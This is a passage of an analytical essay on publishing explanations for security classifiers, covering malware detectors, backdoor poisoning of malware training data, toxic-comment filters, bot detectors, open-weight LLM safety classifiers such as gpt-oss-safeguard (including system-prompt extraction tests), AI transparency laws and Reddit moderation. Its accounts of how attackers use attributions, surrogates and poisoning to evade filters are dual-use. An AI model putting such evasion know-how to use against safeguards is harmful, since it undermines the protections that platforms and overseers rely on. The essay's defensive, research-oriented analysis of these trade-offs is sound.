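A quirk of the training data is a particularly bad feature for a detector to rely on, because malware can do its harm without it. Sometimes the detector misses new malware that happens to lack the quirk, even though nobody tried to evade detection. If an operator publishes attributions before finding such a quirk, attackers may learn of a feature they can change without making their malware less harmful.

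Outside reviewers might find it too, but they would often need more than the attributions. Anyone could see that a connection's start time is a strange reason to call it malicious, but a reviewer would have to know how the logging system worked to diagnose the lost events. Gwak and colleagues had that knowledge, the data and the model, so they could make the repairs without publishing anything.

### Few tests with real analysts

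It is much less clear how much explanations help analysts decide whether an alert is real. Nadeem and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers and selected 75 for close study. Of these, 58% offered explanations to support the people who use a model. Only 14% of the literature they reviewed included a user study, and the median study had eight participants.

Analysts' time is expensive, so researchers tend to measure things that don't require it, such as how closely an explanation matches the model and how quickly it can be computed. In 17 of the studies, it was unclear who the explanation was for. Another six assumed that the detector's user had also designed it, although users and designers often work in different departments or even different organisations.

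The existing results are mixed. Analysts in one study found a picture of the model's approximate decision path generally helpful. Analysts in another study could need a full day to get used to a fairly simple tool that listed the most unusual events. Another tool let analysts explore a random forest of about 100 decision trees, but Nadeem and colleagues doubt that exploring it makes the model any easier to understand.

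Researchers could measure how much explanations help analysts by giving them the same alerts with and without explanations, then comparing their mistakes and the time they took. Without more studies of this kind, nobody can say whether a sentence like Drebin's improves an analyst's decision or only makes the analyst more confident in it. The benefit to designers is better documented, although only 22.3% of the reviewed work was meant for them.

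Tampering with an input can also make its explanation mislead analysts. According to Nadeem and colleagues, small changes to an input can alter either its explanation or the verdict without changing the other. A malware author could in principle evade a detector and hide the features responsible. Keeping explanations private makes this harder to practise but doesn't prevent it.

### Spreading the weight across features

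Designers can also use attributions to judge how easily a detector will fail. Ambra Demontis and colleagues worked on this problem with Drebin itself in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017). A classifier trained in the usual way may put most of its weight on a few features, so an attacker needs to change only those few. Demontis and colleagues trained the weights by minimising

½ Σ wⱼ² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)), with l ≤ wⱼ ≤ u for every j

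Here f(xᵢ) is the score of training app *i*, and yᵢ is 1 for malware and −1 for a harmless app. The first term keeps the weights small, the second penalises mistakes and correct classifications with a small margin, and C sets the balance between them. The new part is the pair of limits on each weight, l and u, which force the classifier to use more features to reach the same score. The limit on negative weights also matters because attackers can often add harmless-looking features, as spammers did to exploit SpamAssassin's negative scores. The resulting detector was harder to evade and only slightly worse at catching malware when nobody was trying to evade it.

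In the four-feature classifier, the contributions were 2.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the threshold was 1.6, so removing the first feature was enough to get the input through. Suppose the designer retrains the classifier so that each feature contributes 0.75, which keeps the total at 3.0. Removing one feature now leaves 2.25, which the service still flags, so the attacker has to remove two, which leaves 1.5 and lets the input pass.

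One simple measure of evenness is the average size of the attributions divided by the largest. This ratio is 0.75/2.0 = 0.375 for the original classifier and 1 for the even one.

Evenness also affects how useful the attributions are to an attacker. The table shows the attacker's chance of success in a single attempt, assuming the attacker can remove any of the four features without breaking the attack.

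| Attacker | Original classifier | Even classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Removes one feature at random | 25% | 0% |
| Removes one feature, knowing the attributions | 100% | 0% |
| Removes two features at random | 50% | 100% |
| Removes two features, knowing the attributions | 100% | 100% |

Publishing the even classifier's attributions would not make this evasion easier for either kind of attacker, because every feature is as good a target as any other. But an attacker who can remove two features and knows nothing about the weights does better against the even classifier than against the original one. Spreading the weight therefore helps most when each change is hard for the attacker to make and the attacker is likely to know the weights anyway.

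Real detectors have thousands of features, and their attributions vary from one app to another. Marco Melis, Demontis and colleagues tested whether evenness still predicts robustness in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020). Across two data sets and five learning algorithms, they found that detectors with more even attributions were generally harder to evade. This held for Integrated Gradients and for a method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. The plain gradient was not a reliable guide, perhaps because it doesn't reflect which features an app has.

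The result gives designers a warning sign that is fairly easy to check before release. It is still only a correlation, and evenly spread attributions could all fall on features that malware can easily do without.

### Attackers who explain their own models

Attackers have used explanations too, at least in research. Nadeem and colleagues describe one team that used Integrated Gradients to find the few bytes of a malicious file that most affected a detector's output, and another that used counterfactual explanations to choose which features to manipulate in training data. Such studies show that an attack using explanations can work, but they don't necessarily show how much the explanations helped.

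Rosenberg, Meir and colleagues tried to measure that contribution in *Generating End-to-End Adversarial Examples for Malware Classifiers Using Explainability* (2020). They worked for Deep Instinct, a security company, and attacked a published malware classifier based on decision trees. They trained a neural network as a surrogate model, computed attributions on it, and used these to choose which features of a malicious program to alter while keeping the program working. For comparison, they repeated the attack with the features ranked at random.

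They also varied how much the surrogate had in common with the target. These are the shares of previously detected malware that got through, using SHAP as the explanation method:

| What the surrogate and the target shared | With explanations | With a random ranking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training data and features | 37.7% | 36.4% | 1.3 points |
| Same features, different training data | 35.1% | 11.5% | 23.5 points |
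| Different training data, only some features in common | 34.4% | 0.1% | 34.3 points |

At face value, explanations helped a poorly informed attacker a great deal and a well-informed one hardly at all. However, the column for random rankings shows them doing much worse when only the training data changes, which is puzzling because a random ranking doesn't depend on what the surrogate has learned. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's lack of knowledge. They give a single figure for each condition, with no range over repeated draws, so luck may account for some of the difference.

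The defender released none of these explanations. In Oksuz and colleagues' formula for marginal gain, attributions that attackers compute on their own surrogate belong in K, what they already know, and only an explanation from the defender counts as *e*. The differences in the table therefore measure the value of having explanations at all, not the extra harm that publication would do.

That extra harm depends on how much better the real attributions are than the attacker's own. Rosenberg and colleagues used the same explanation method to rank the features of the surrogate and the target, then compared the rankings. Their measure of agreement gave more weight to the most important features, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The rankings scored 0.92 or higher even when the two models had different training data and shared only some features.

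The table gives a rough idea of how much publishing attributions might help an attacker. With the poorest surrogate, 34.4% of the malware got through, and with the best, 37.7%. If access to the real attributions made the same difference, publishing them would raise the share that gets through by about three percentage points. This is only suggestive, because the target also changed between conditions and nobody tested the target's own attributions.

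Seeing inside the real model may not give defenders better explanations than attackers have. An earlier study by Warnecke and others found that methods with access to a model's internals worked better on security tasks than methods that only query it. But attackers can see inside their surrogates, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that SHAP, which they classed as a query-only method, worked about as well for their purpose as the others.

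About two thirds of the malware was still detected, whichever explanation method the attackers used. Attackers can change a program only so much before it stops working, and knowing the weights better doesn't remove that limit.

Sun, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Mate! Are You Really Aware?*, tested how well such attacks carry over to other detectors. They assumed that the attacker knew everything about one malware classifier but not how the others worked internally. They used SHAP on the known model to guide changes to Android malware, which lowered the detection rates of eight research detectors by 91.75% on average.

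The altered files also got past an average of 37 antivirus engines, about 62% of those on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many engines. Some of these engines may have missed the original files as well, so the figure doesn't show how many the alterations fooled. In one example from the paper, 21 of 60 engines did not flag the unaltered malware.

Changes that helped malware evade one detector also worked on another to the extent that both relied on the same features that attackers could change. This weakens the case for keeping attributions secret. If a company's detector uses much the same features as a public model, attackers can learn a good deal about it from the public model without seeing the company's attributions. Secrecy gives more protection when the company's features differ from those in common use.

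Sun and colleagues also used their measurements for defence. They suggest training without features that can easily flip a verdict but otherwise contribute little. A company can do this with private attributions, making an attacker's knowledge of a public model less useful.

### Explanations and poisoned training data

Some attackers may try to influence a detector during its training. Security companies often train on files that the public submits to shared collections, and an attacker can submit files too. *Exploring Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who submits harmless programs containing a marker, an inconspicuous pattern of feature values. The programs have to be harmless because the attacker doesn't control their labels. The detector learns to treat the marker as a sign of harmlessness and may later pass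 malware that carries it.

The researchers attacked two malware detectors, one based on decision trees and the other a neural network, using a public data set with 600,000 labelled training files and 2,351 features. They used SHAP values to choose the marker. Planting 6,000 files, or 1% of the training data, with a marker of only eight features reduced the tree-based detector's success on marked malware to under 3%. Before the poisoning, the detector had caught all of this malware. Its accuracy on ordinary files hardly changed, so the company's routine tests would probably not have revealed the problem.

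In this version of the attack, the attacker has the real model and computes its explanations directly. Severi and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker who knew which features the real detector used but had to compute SHAP values on a surrogate model. With a marker of 16 features, this attacker reduced the tree-based model's detection of marked malware by about 82%. The same strategy with the real model's SHAP values reduced detection to almost zero. Access to the real model therefore added about 18 percentage points to the reduction, which gives some idea of how much releasing all its explanations might help an attacker.

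Both of these attackers could set any feature. In practice, changing a program's features may break it, and the researchers found only 17 features that they could set reliably in real files. They excluded most of the others because the data set stores them as hashes, which they judged too hard to control. A more persistent attacker might control more.

With only those 17 features, the advantage of having the real model became much less clear. The tree-based detector caught 54.5% of the marked malware when the attacker used a surrogate and 44.6% when the attacker could query the real model to estimate SHAP values. It caught 55.8% with the most effective of the full-access markers that the researchers later used to test defences. Full access can hardly be worse than queries alone, so differences of around ten points may be due to chance or to details of the experiments. Having the real model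 may have helped more against the neural network, which caught 41% of the marked malware when the attacker had full access and used the best strategy, compared with 56.8% when the attacker used a surrogate.

The 2020 paper compares three attack strategies, all of which use SHAP values, so it doesn't measure how much explanations add to the attack's success. Nadeem and colleagues write that SHAP made this attack up to three times as successful as a greedy algorithm that didn't use explanations, but the strategy that the 2020 paper calls greedy also uses SHAP values.

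The survey may wrongly treat that greedy strategy as a baseline without explanations. With the 17 features, the greedy strategy got 17% of marked malware past the tree-based detector, while another strategy got 44% past it, or 2.6 times as much. The survey cites the 2021 conference version, *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, so its figure could also come from an experiment the researchers added later. The 2020 results show that some ways of using SHAP work better than others, but not how well the attacker would have done without it.

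Explanations also helped the researchers detect the poisoning. They assumed the company had a smaller set of files it could trust, trained a clean model on those, and used the model's SHAP values to select the 32 most important features. They then ran a standard outlier detection program on only these features. Against two of the three strategies, the program removed all 6,000 planted files, and the malware detectors again caught more than 99% of the marked malware. Without the selection, the program found only 60 to 70 of the planted files.

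The filter also threw out between 11,000 and 15,400 harmless files, though a company with hundreds of thousands of them could probably spare that many. A later paper, *Make Data Reliable*, also proposes using explanations to clean poisoned malware data. In both cases the defender can keep the explanations private.

The filter failed against the greedy strategy, which chooses markers that resemble ordinary harmless programs. The filter removed only 204 of the 6,000 planted files from the tree-based detector's training data. But staying hidden made the attack much less effective. With the 17 features, the detector still caught 83% of the malware carrying the greedy marker, even without a filter.

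## Harmful-content classifiers with published attributions, open weights or withheld details

An attacker can change malware only in ways that keep it working. People who write abusive comments have more freedom, since they can express the same contempt in many different words. They also know the language, so they start with a fair idea of what a filter will flag.

### A comment filter that follows explicit words

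Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used SHAP to examine a classifier that labels online comments as toxic or non-toxic. They started with RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model, and trained it on 20,000 comments from Civil Comments, a public collection from 50 news sites. Every comment in the collection has a toxicity score, and they counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic. They then tested the classifier on 4,000 comments it had not seen:

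| | Classifier said toxic | Classifier said non-toxic |
|---|---|---|
| 316 toxic comments | 196 | 120 |
| 3,684 non-toxic comments | 118 | 3,566 |

The classifier got 3,762 comments right, an accuracy of 94%. (The paper's count of 3,566 correct answers leaves out the toxic comments the classifier caught.) Labeling every comment non-toxic would have scored 92%. The classifier missed 38% of the toxic comments, and 38% of the comments it flagged were non-toxic. It was better at ranking comments, with an AUC (the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random non-toxic one) of 0.94.

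For comments that the classifier correctly flagged, SHAP attributed most of the prediction to a few explicit insults and emotionally charged words. The classifier's reliance on such words also seemed to cause mistakes. Some false positives came from a single swear word or political term in a comment that wasn't abusive. The toxic comments that the classifier missed tended to be indirect or to depend on context, and their attributions were weak and spread out. Integrated Gradients divided the attribution among more words, which captured more of the context but made the explanations harder to read.

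Dhara and Sheth reached these conclusions by reading selected examples. They don't report how many they read, or what share of the 238 mistakes came from explicit words. They also didn't test quantitatively whether the explanations matched the classifier's behaviour, for example by deleting a highlighted word to see if the verdict changed. Some of the mistakes may be disagreements about labels, because a comment that scores 0.49 counts as non-toxic and one that scores 0.51 counts as toxic. One false alarm in the paper is a sarcastic remark about a politician that a reasonable moderator might also have flagged.

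If one word causes many false alarms, the developer can still add training examples in which people use it harmlessly, retrain the classifier, and count the false alarms again. In the meantime, the site can send comments to a human moderator when a single word supplies most of the score. The attributions are less useful for fixing missed abuse. If every word in an abusive comment has a small attribution, the developer learns that the classifier missed something but not what it should have detected. Fixing that probably takes more training examples of indirect abuse, or a classifier that also takes the comment being answered as input.

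Hostile writers learn very little from the study because they already evade filters well without its explanations. Hardly anyone needs SHAP to discover that an abuse filter reacts to abusive words, and a writer whose comment disappears will probably suspect the rudest word first. Sometimes the blunt wording is also part of the harm, so a filter that makes a writer replace a threat with a vague hint has reduced the harm even if the hint gets through.

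A platform would give away more if it published exact attributions for its live filter. Some would be surprising, such as those showing that harmless words happen to lower the score, and these would be the valuable ones to an attacker. SpamAssassin's negative scores caused this kind of trouble. The surprising attributions are also the ones the platform's own developers most need to see.

### Testing a bot detector before release

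Developers can estimate how easily people could game a classifier without publishing anything about it. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, proposed a test that needs only the classifier's outputs. They define the responsiveness of a prediction as

ρ(x) = probability that f(x′) is a target output

Here x is the original input, f is the classifier, and x′ is a version of x that someone could produce. For a bot detector, x describes an account and the target output is "human".

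The developer first lists the features an account's owner can change and any rules that link them. For instance, an inactive account must have zero posts, and posting more often may also increase the number of links. A program then generates random versions of the account that obey these rules. The developer runs the classifier on all of them and counts how many get the target output.

The number of versions needed can be quite small. To conclude that responsiveness is below a threshold τ, with at most a probability α of wrongly reaching that conclusion, the developer needs

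n > log α / log(1 − τ)

versions, even if none of them gets through. With both τ and α at 0.05, the minimum is 59. If 5% of the possible versions did get through, the chance that all 59 would fail is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%.

Cheon and colleagues tried this on Twitter accounts that earlier researchers had labelled as bots or humans. They trained many regression models and compared three procedures for choosing one that bots couldn't easily game, along with a baseline that ignored gaming. Each procedure picked the most accurate model that passed its own check.

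| How the procedure dealt with gaming | Models that passed | Gameable predictions, as reported | Gameable predictions, actual | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored it (baseline) | 901 of 901 | 63.0% | 60.0% | 0.763 |
| Used only features that bots can't change | 370 of 370 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.570 |
| Tested models with a simplified description of possible changes | 687 of 901 | 0.0% | 57.1% | 0.754 |
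| Tested models with the exact description | 76 of 901 | 9.9% | 9.9% | 0.727 |

Using only unchangeable features stopped the gaming but left the detector little better than random guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5. The exact test cut the share of gameable predictions from 60% to about 10% and lowered AUC by 0.036. This looks like a very good trade-off, although only 76 of the 901 models passed.

The simplified test gave the most misleading result. The chosen model was nearly as accurate as the baseline and seemed impossible to game, but bots could game 57.1% of its predictions. A company relying on this test would have believed the problem was gone when it was almost unchanged.

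Responsiveness can also help show how much publication could help an attacker. The definition assumes that every feasible change is equally likely, so ρ describes an attacker who guesses. Cheon and colleagues also define ρ_max, which is 1 if any feasible change works and 0 otherwise, and so describes an attacker who knows exactly what to do. In the original four-feature classifier, if the attacker can remove one feature, ρ is 0.25 and ρ_max is 1, so information could raise the chance of success in a single attempt by at most 0.75. With even attributions, both numbers were zero for that attacker.

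A detector can therefore pass a responsiveness test and still be risky to publish attributions for. Suppose that 4% of the possible changes to a bot account would fool the detector, which is below the 5% threshold. A bot operator guessing at random would need about 17 tries for a 50% chance of success, but accurate attributions might point to a successful change immediately. A developer who plans to publish attributions should search for any change that works, not just check that such changes are rare. Random sampling can find one but can't prove that none exists.

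The results also depend on the developer's list of what bots can change. If a bot operator can alter a feature treated as fixed, the true susceptibility is higher than the measured value. Cheon and colleagues recommend repeating the test with several plausible lists. They didn't release the chosen detector to see how real bots responded, so the table shows how well the procedures performed under the researchers' assumptions.

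Low responsiveness isn't always desirable, either. In another experiment, the same team trained a model to predict which defendants would be rearrested. The test found that 17.3% of the defendants predicted to be rearrested had essentially no way to get a different prediction, even by clearing their criminal history. If a detector mistakes a normal account for a bot, the account's owner could get stuck in the same way.

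### What open weights disclose

Companies that run language models use safety classifiers to check what people ask and what the model answers. Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard are among the classifiers with open weights, which means anyone can download the numbers the classifier learned in training and run it.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes Llama Guard and ShieldGemma as having built-in definitions of unsafe content and a fixed set of categories. Someone who downloads such a model gets the definitions along with the weights. They can run it privately as often as they like and compute attributions by any method.

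People who download a classifier's open weights still don't learn everything about a service that uses it. The service's operator may have trained its copy further, chosen its own threshold or added other checks, and may not disclose which classifier it uses.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in two sizes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the developer gives the model a written policy along with each piece of content, and the model returns a conclusion with its reasoning. A gaming forum could write a policy about cheating, for instance, and a review site could write one about fake reviews. A traditional classifier has to infer the policy from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the policy means retraining the classifier.

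OpenAI said it wanted the release to bring feedback from researchers and people who work in online safety, and to give everyone access to a method it already used internally. It developed the release with ROOST, an organisation that builds open safety tools. ROOST's chief technology officer, Vinay Rao, said that organisations "deserve to freely study, modify and use critical safety technologies".

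These reasons fit Swire's open source situation well. Many independent sites need a classifier, OpenAI can't identify all of them in advance, and most couldn't build one themselves. People downloaded the larger model 5,595 times in one month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models (OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*). The sites also write different policies, so a post that gets past one site may not get past another. A weakness in the shared weights could still affect them all.

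OpenAI did not release Safety Reasoner, the classifier that protects its own products, but gpt-oss-safeguard is an open version of the same approach. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares Safety Reasoner with the two open models on an internal test that gives the model several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if it is right about all of them. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, the larger open model 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. These scores look low because the test is strict. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent mistakes, would score about 47%.

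On two public tests, the open models did about as well as Safety Reasoner. On OpenAI's 2022 moderation data, all three scored about 83% on F1, a measure that combines missed violations and false alarms. On ToxicChat, a set of questions people asked a chatbot, Safety Reasoner scored 81.3% and the open models 79.3% and 79.9%. Outsiders can therefore study a model closely related to OpenAI's private classifier, though it is unknown how far a weakness in one carries over to the other.

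OpenAI has also disclosed the general arrangement of its defences. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers pick out relevant content for Safety Reasoner to review. As with Chrome's phishing filter, content the first stage misses never reaches the better model, though OpenAI says it sets up the first stage to miss very little. An attacker would probably gain more from attributions for the small classifiers than from studying the model OpenAI released, but these classifiers get much less attention because they are less interesting.

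OpenAI also acknowledges two limitations of gpt-oss-safeguard. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it, and its reasoning takes a lot of compute. In some of the company's recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute.

### The policy is easy to change but hard to hide

The separate policy can make repairs much faster. If people find a gap in the rules, a site can rewrite them and use the new version at once. OpenAI says it starts with stricter policies when it launches a new model, then adjusts them as it learns about the risks. A flaw in the weights takes longer to fix, because somebody has to retrain the model and every site has to download the new version. OpenAI can't withdraw the copies people already have.

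A private policy also gives a site some protection, even when the model is public. An attacker who downloads gpt-oss-safeguard can't exactly reproduce the site's decisions without the policy text. However, sites normally tell users their rules, so an attacker can write a fair imitation. The internal version is likely to be more specific. OpenAI recommends including four to six short examples near the boundary between allowed and forbidden content. If those examples leaked, an attacker would learn much more from them than from the general rules, since they show almost exactly where the boundary is.

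OpenAI tested whether users could get the models to reveal their system prompt, the instructions that would normally contain the policy. The larger model did not reveal it in 99.3% of tests, and the smaller one in 86.7%. The tests used the models as chatbots, which OpenAI advises against. In the recommended use, only the site sees the output, so the person who posted the content would not see the instructions even if the model repeated them.

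### Reasoning written out in words

A policy-reading classifier can explain a decision in ordinary sentences, for example that a post breaks the rule against dehumanising language because it compares a group of people to animals. Written reasoning like this connects the content to a rule, which is usually what a moderator wants to know. Unlike a feature attribution, which gives each word a number without referring to the policy, it doesn't measure how much each word mattered.

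According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-safeguard produces its full reasoning, in which it works through the policy and considers borderline cases, and a separate answer in the format the site requested. The answer can be a single digit, a digit with the rule number, or a verdict with a sentence or two of justification. OpenAI claims that asking for a justification makes the model reason more carefully and often catches things that a plain verdict misses, but gives no figures for this in its guide.

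OpenAI warns that the full reasoning is for developers and people who work in safety, and that sites should not show it to general users. The technical report suggests that this is because the reasoning can include invented material, or language that doesn't reflect the policy the model is supposed to apply. This can happen because OpenAI did not train the models to produce any particular kind of reasoning, so that developers could see how the models reach their decisions. OpenAI's stated concern is that the reasoning may be wrong or inappropriate, not that it may help people evade the classifier.

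If the reasoning can describe the wrong policy, developers and moderators can't assume that it gives the real cause of the verdict. A developer can check by removing the phrase cited in the reasoning and running the classifier again. If the verdict stays the same, either the reasoning was wrong or something else in the post was enough to break the rule. A developer could also change the relevant rule and see whether the verdict changes as it should. Attributions can help with the first test but not much with the second, unless the developer computes them for the policy as well as the post.

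The full reasoning could be more useful to an attacker than a short justification, especially if the policy is private. It may include quotes from the policy, exceptions to it, or a counterfactual explanation of what would have made the post acceptable. A short justification that names the rule reveals less and is closer to what users can reasonably expect when a site removes their post.

Short justifications are not necessarily more truthful, though. The model writes them too, and a single sentence citing the right rule can be more convincing than a rambling page of visibly confused reasoning. It seems sensible for the site to keep the full reasoning for its own checks, even if it shows users only the short version.

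### When a published attribution adds something

If every part of a classifier is public, publishing its attributions gives attackers very little, because they can already compute the same numbers. In the formula for marginal gain, the model belongs in K, what the attacker knows beforehand, so adding the explanation *e* hardly changes the result. Publishing the attributions does save some effort and may help people who don't know how to run the model. It may also draw attention to a weakness that nobody had bothered to look for, as may have happened with the rules posted to SpamAssassin's mailing list.

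Suppose a classifier sits behind a service that returns scores, and somebody wants to know which words in a 200-word comment led to its removal. They can submit the whole comment and then 200 versions that each leave out one word. At a limit of 20 submissions a day, the 201 queries take 11 days. The operator has plenty of time to notice and may change the classifier before they finish. An explanation attached to the first reply would give them similar information at once. Someone with the weights could run all 201 versions privately, probably in minutes.

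These tests measure the effect of removing each word, which isn't always the same as the word's SHAP value but may be more useful to an attacker. If the service returns only verdicts, the attacker learns less from each query. Most of the 200 shorter comments might still come back as "removed", leaving the attacker with little idea of which words mattered more than others. An attribution then adds more than it would if the service returned scores.

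Many services will fall between these two cases. For example, a site may run an open-weight model with a private policy. Attackers can study the model but have to guess the policy, so they can learn something from an explanation of a real decision that they can't learn from the model alone. The same is true if the site has fine-tuned the model on its own data. Before treating attributions as harmless, an operator should check that everything that affects the decision is public, not just the weights.

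Publishing attributions can help defenders more when the weights are open. A small forum that runs gpt-oss-safeguard may have nobody who can compute attributions or work out why the model keeps flagging harmless posts. If another site publishes a finding that the model overreacts to a certain term, the forum can add a clarifying sentence to its policy the same day. Many defenders could not have found this themselves, although attackers could have. A private classifier has no outside operators who could benefit this way.

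### What frontier developers may withhold

Governments have begun to require developers of the most capable AI models to publish documents about risk. These documents may describe safety classifiers, among other protections, so lawmakers have had to decide how much a developer can leave out.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks (Business and Professions Code section 22757.12). When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments. They may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws.

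Under the law, a developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as that reason permits, and keep the unredacted information for five years. A separate rule forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer could therefore withhold details of how a classifier for dangerous biology requests fails if publishing them would endanger the public, but it could not knowingly claim that the classifier never fails.

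Under Measure 10.2 of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, companies that sign the code publish summaries of their safety framework and their reports on each model where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out commercial secrets and details that would weaken a safety or security measure if made public. The summary of a model report must still include a high-level description of the risk assessment results and the protections in place.

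The regulator, the EU's AI Office, gets much more. Under Measure 7.7, it has access to the complete model report, with only the redactions that national security laws require. Under Measure 10.1, it can also ask for a detailed description of the protections, which the company has to keep for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
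| What the public sees | Framework and risk summaries, with redactions | Summaries of the framework and model reports, with removals |
| Security reasons for leaving things out | Cybersecurity, public safety, national security | Keeping safety and security protections effective |
| Commercial reasons | Trade secrets | Sensitive commercial information |
| Explanation of what is missing | Required as far as the reason permits | Not required by Measure 10.2 |
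| Who holds the full version | The developer, for five years | The developer and the AI Office |

The EU's wording addresses evasion more directly than California's. Its test is whether publication would make a protection less effective, which depends on how much more an attacker could do with the published information, although the code doesn't require companies to measure this. California's grounds for redaction are broader, but its readers at least learn that something is missing and roughly why, which makes it easier for an outsider to challenge a doubtful redaction.

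The EU arrangement has the advantage that someone outside the company can compare the summary with the original. California's redaction clause requires the developer to keep the original but not to send it to anyone. However, large developers can confidentially send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, according to the bill's official digest, which the law firm Sidley reproduces.

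Neither set of rules requires a developer to publish a classifier's weights or attributions. The redaction clauses apply only to information a developer would otherwise have to include in its documents. Telling the public that a classifier checks requests about biology, and roughly how well it works, helps people judge the company's safety claims and gives attackers little help. An exact threshold or a list of known failures would be much more useful to an attacker. A company can usually publish the general description without these sensitive details, so they are a poor reason to withhold it.

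SB 53 binds the developers it covers, while signing the EU code is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators presume that companies following the code comply with the AI Act, which saves them paperwork. Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could enforce the underlying duties from 2 August 2026.

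More US states are adopting laws of this kind. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have enacted their own rules on transparency and safety frameworks for frontier AI. California was still deciding how to implement SB 53 in November 2026, according to *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026).

California has also adopted laws that set standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026). An auditor with access to a classifier and its attributions could look for the kind of weakness SHAP revealed in the comment filter and report it privately to the developer. The auditor could also check whether a redaction protects the public or only spares the company embarrassment. Both checks depend on how much the developer is required to show the auditor.

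## Reasons given to moderated users on Reddit and under EU law

An auditor may see how a classifier reached a decision, but a user whose post is removed often gets a one-sentence explanation or none. That explanation can identify the rule the post broke or the words that triggered the filter.

Showing users the matched text as well as the rule matters most when the filter is wrong. On the discussion site Reddit, a configurable filter called AutoModerator removed a comment about people who were "already too entrenched in education". *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) quotes the log entry, in which the rule is a ban on transgender topics and the match is a four-letter string inside the word "entrenched". The commenter would need to see the match to understand what had happened and point out the mistake.

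When the filter is right, a well-meaning author usually finds it more useful to know which rule they broke than which word triggered the filter. From the rule they can learn what the community objects to, whereas a highlighted word suggests that a synonym would be fine. The exact word is more useful to a hostile author, who can already read the rules and now knows what to replace. Published SHAP attributions would give them the same help for every word in the comment.

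A moderator can also say what in the post broke the rule, such as somebody's home address. This explanation is more specific than the rule, but doesn't reveal how the filter caught the post.

### Removal explanations and later posts

Volunteers moderate most of Reddit's communities, called subreddits, and sometimes reply to a removed post with an explanation. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, studied these explanations in a sample of 32 million posts. They used topic modelling, which groups texts by the words they share, to identify the kinds of explanation moderators gave. They then looked at whether the users posted again and whether moderators removed those posts too.

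The explanations often taught users about the community's norms. Users who received them tended to post better there afterwards, according to the summary of the result in *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023).

The explanations may not have caused the improvement, because moderators chose who got one. They may write one for a newcomer who made an honest mistake but not for an obvious troll, and the newcomer would probably have done better anyway. Communities with time to write explanations may also have clearer rules. A statistical model can adjust for recorded differences, but not for a moderator's unrecorded impression that somebody meant well. Assigning explanations at random would avoid this problem.

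Even a randomised trial could not distinguish users who had learned the rule from users who had learned to get round the filter if it counted only later removals, because both groups would have fewer posts removed. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) write in *Who, Why, and How* that it remains unclear which kind of learning explains why people keep posting after an explanation.

Their own study covers 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025, but its measure of compliance has the same weakness. They estimated the probability that a user had withdrawn, meaning that their posting fell unusually sharply, and the probability that they were resisting, meaning that moderators kept removing an unusually high share of their posts. Compliance was whatever remained:

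P(compliance) = (1 − P(withdrawal)) × (1 − P(resistance))

If both probabilities are 0.1, compliance is 0.81. A reformed user and a successful evader can both get this score, since both keep posting without getting caught again.

With that caveat, users were more compliant after messages from bots than after messages from individual moderators or shared team accounts. More elaborate explanations were associated with less resistance in routine cases but could backfire when the violation was serious. Zhou and colleagues tested 480 interactions of this kind involving message language, and only 33 remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple tests. The results are still some evidence that more detail does not always improve behaviour.

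In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after their posts were removed, and only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. Some of the others were surely wrong. But users who think a removal was a mistake need a way to check, and platforms need a way to learn when those users are right.

Explanations posted in public also reach people other than the moderated user. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* examined 85.5 million posts by 5.9 million users in two large subreddits and found a significant effect on people who had seen someone else's explanation. This is useful when the explanation teaches a rule, but an explanation that names the word that triggered the filter also reveals that word to hostile readers.

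### AutoModerator's settings

AutoModerator removes posts that match conditions moderators have written, such as a list of phrases. Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as Reddit moderators for more than a year and interviewed 16 others. Their paper, *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), describes moderators as relying heavily on the program. The usual argument for keeping AutoModerator's configuration private is that people who could read the whole list would word their posts to avoid it.

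This argument applies much more strongly to the list than to a single reason. If a list has 500 entries, a notice that includes the matching phrase reveals one of them, to someone who has just typed it. Abusers could pool their notices, but they would still learn only about entries they had already triggered. Publishing the configuration would reveal every entry before they had tried any.

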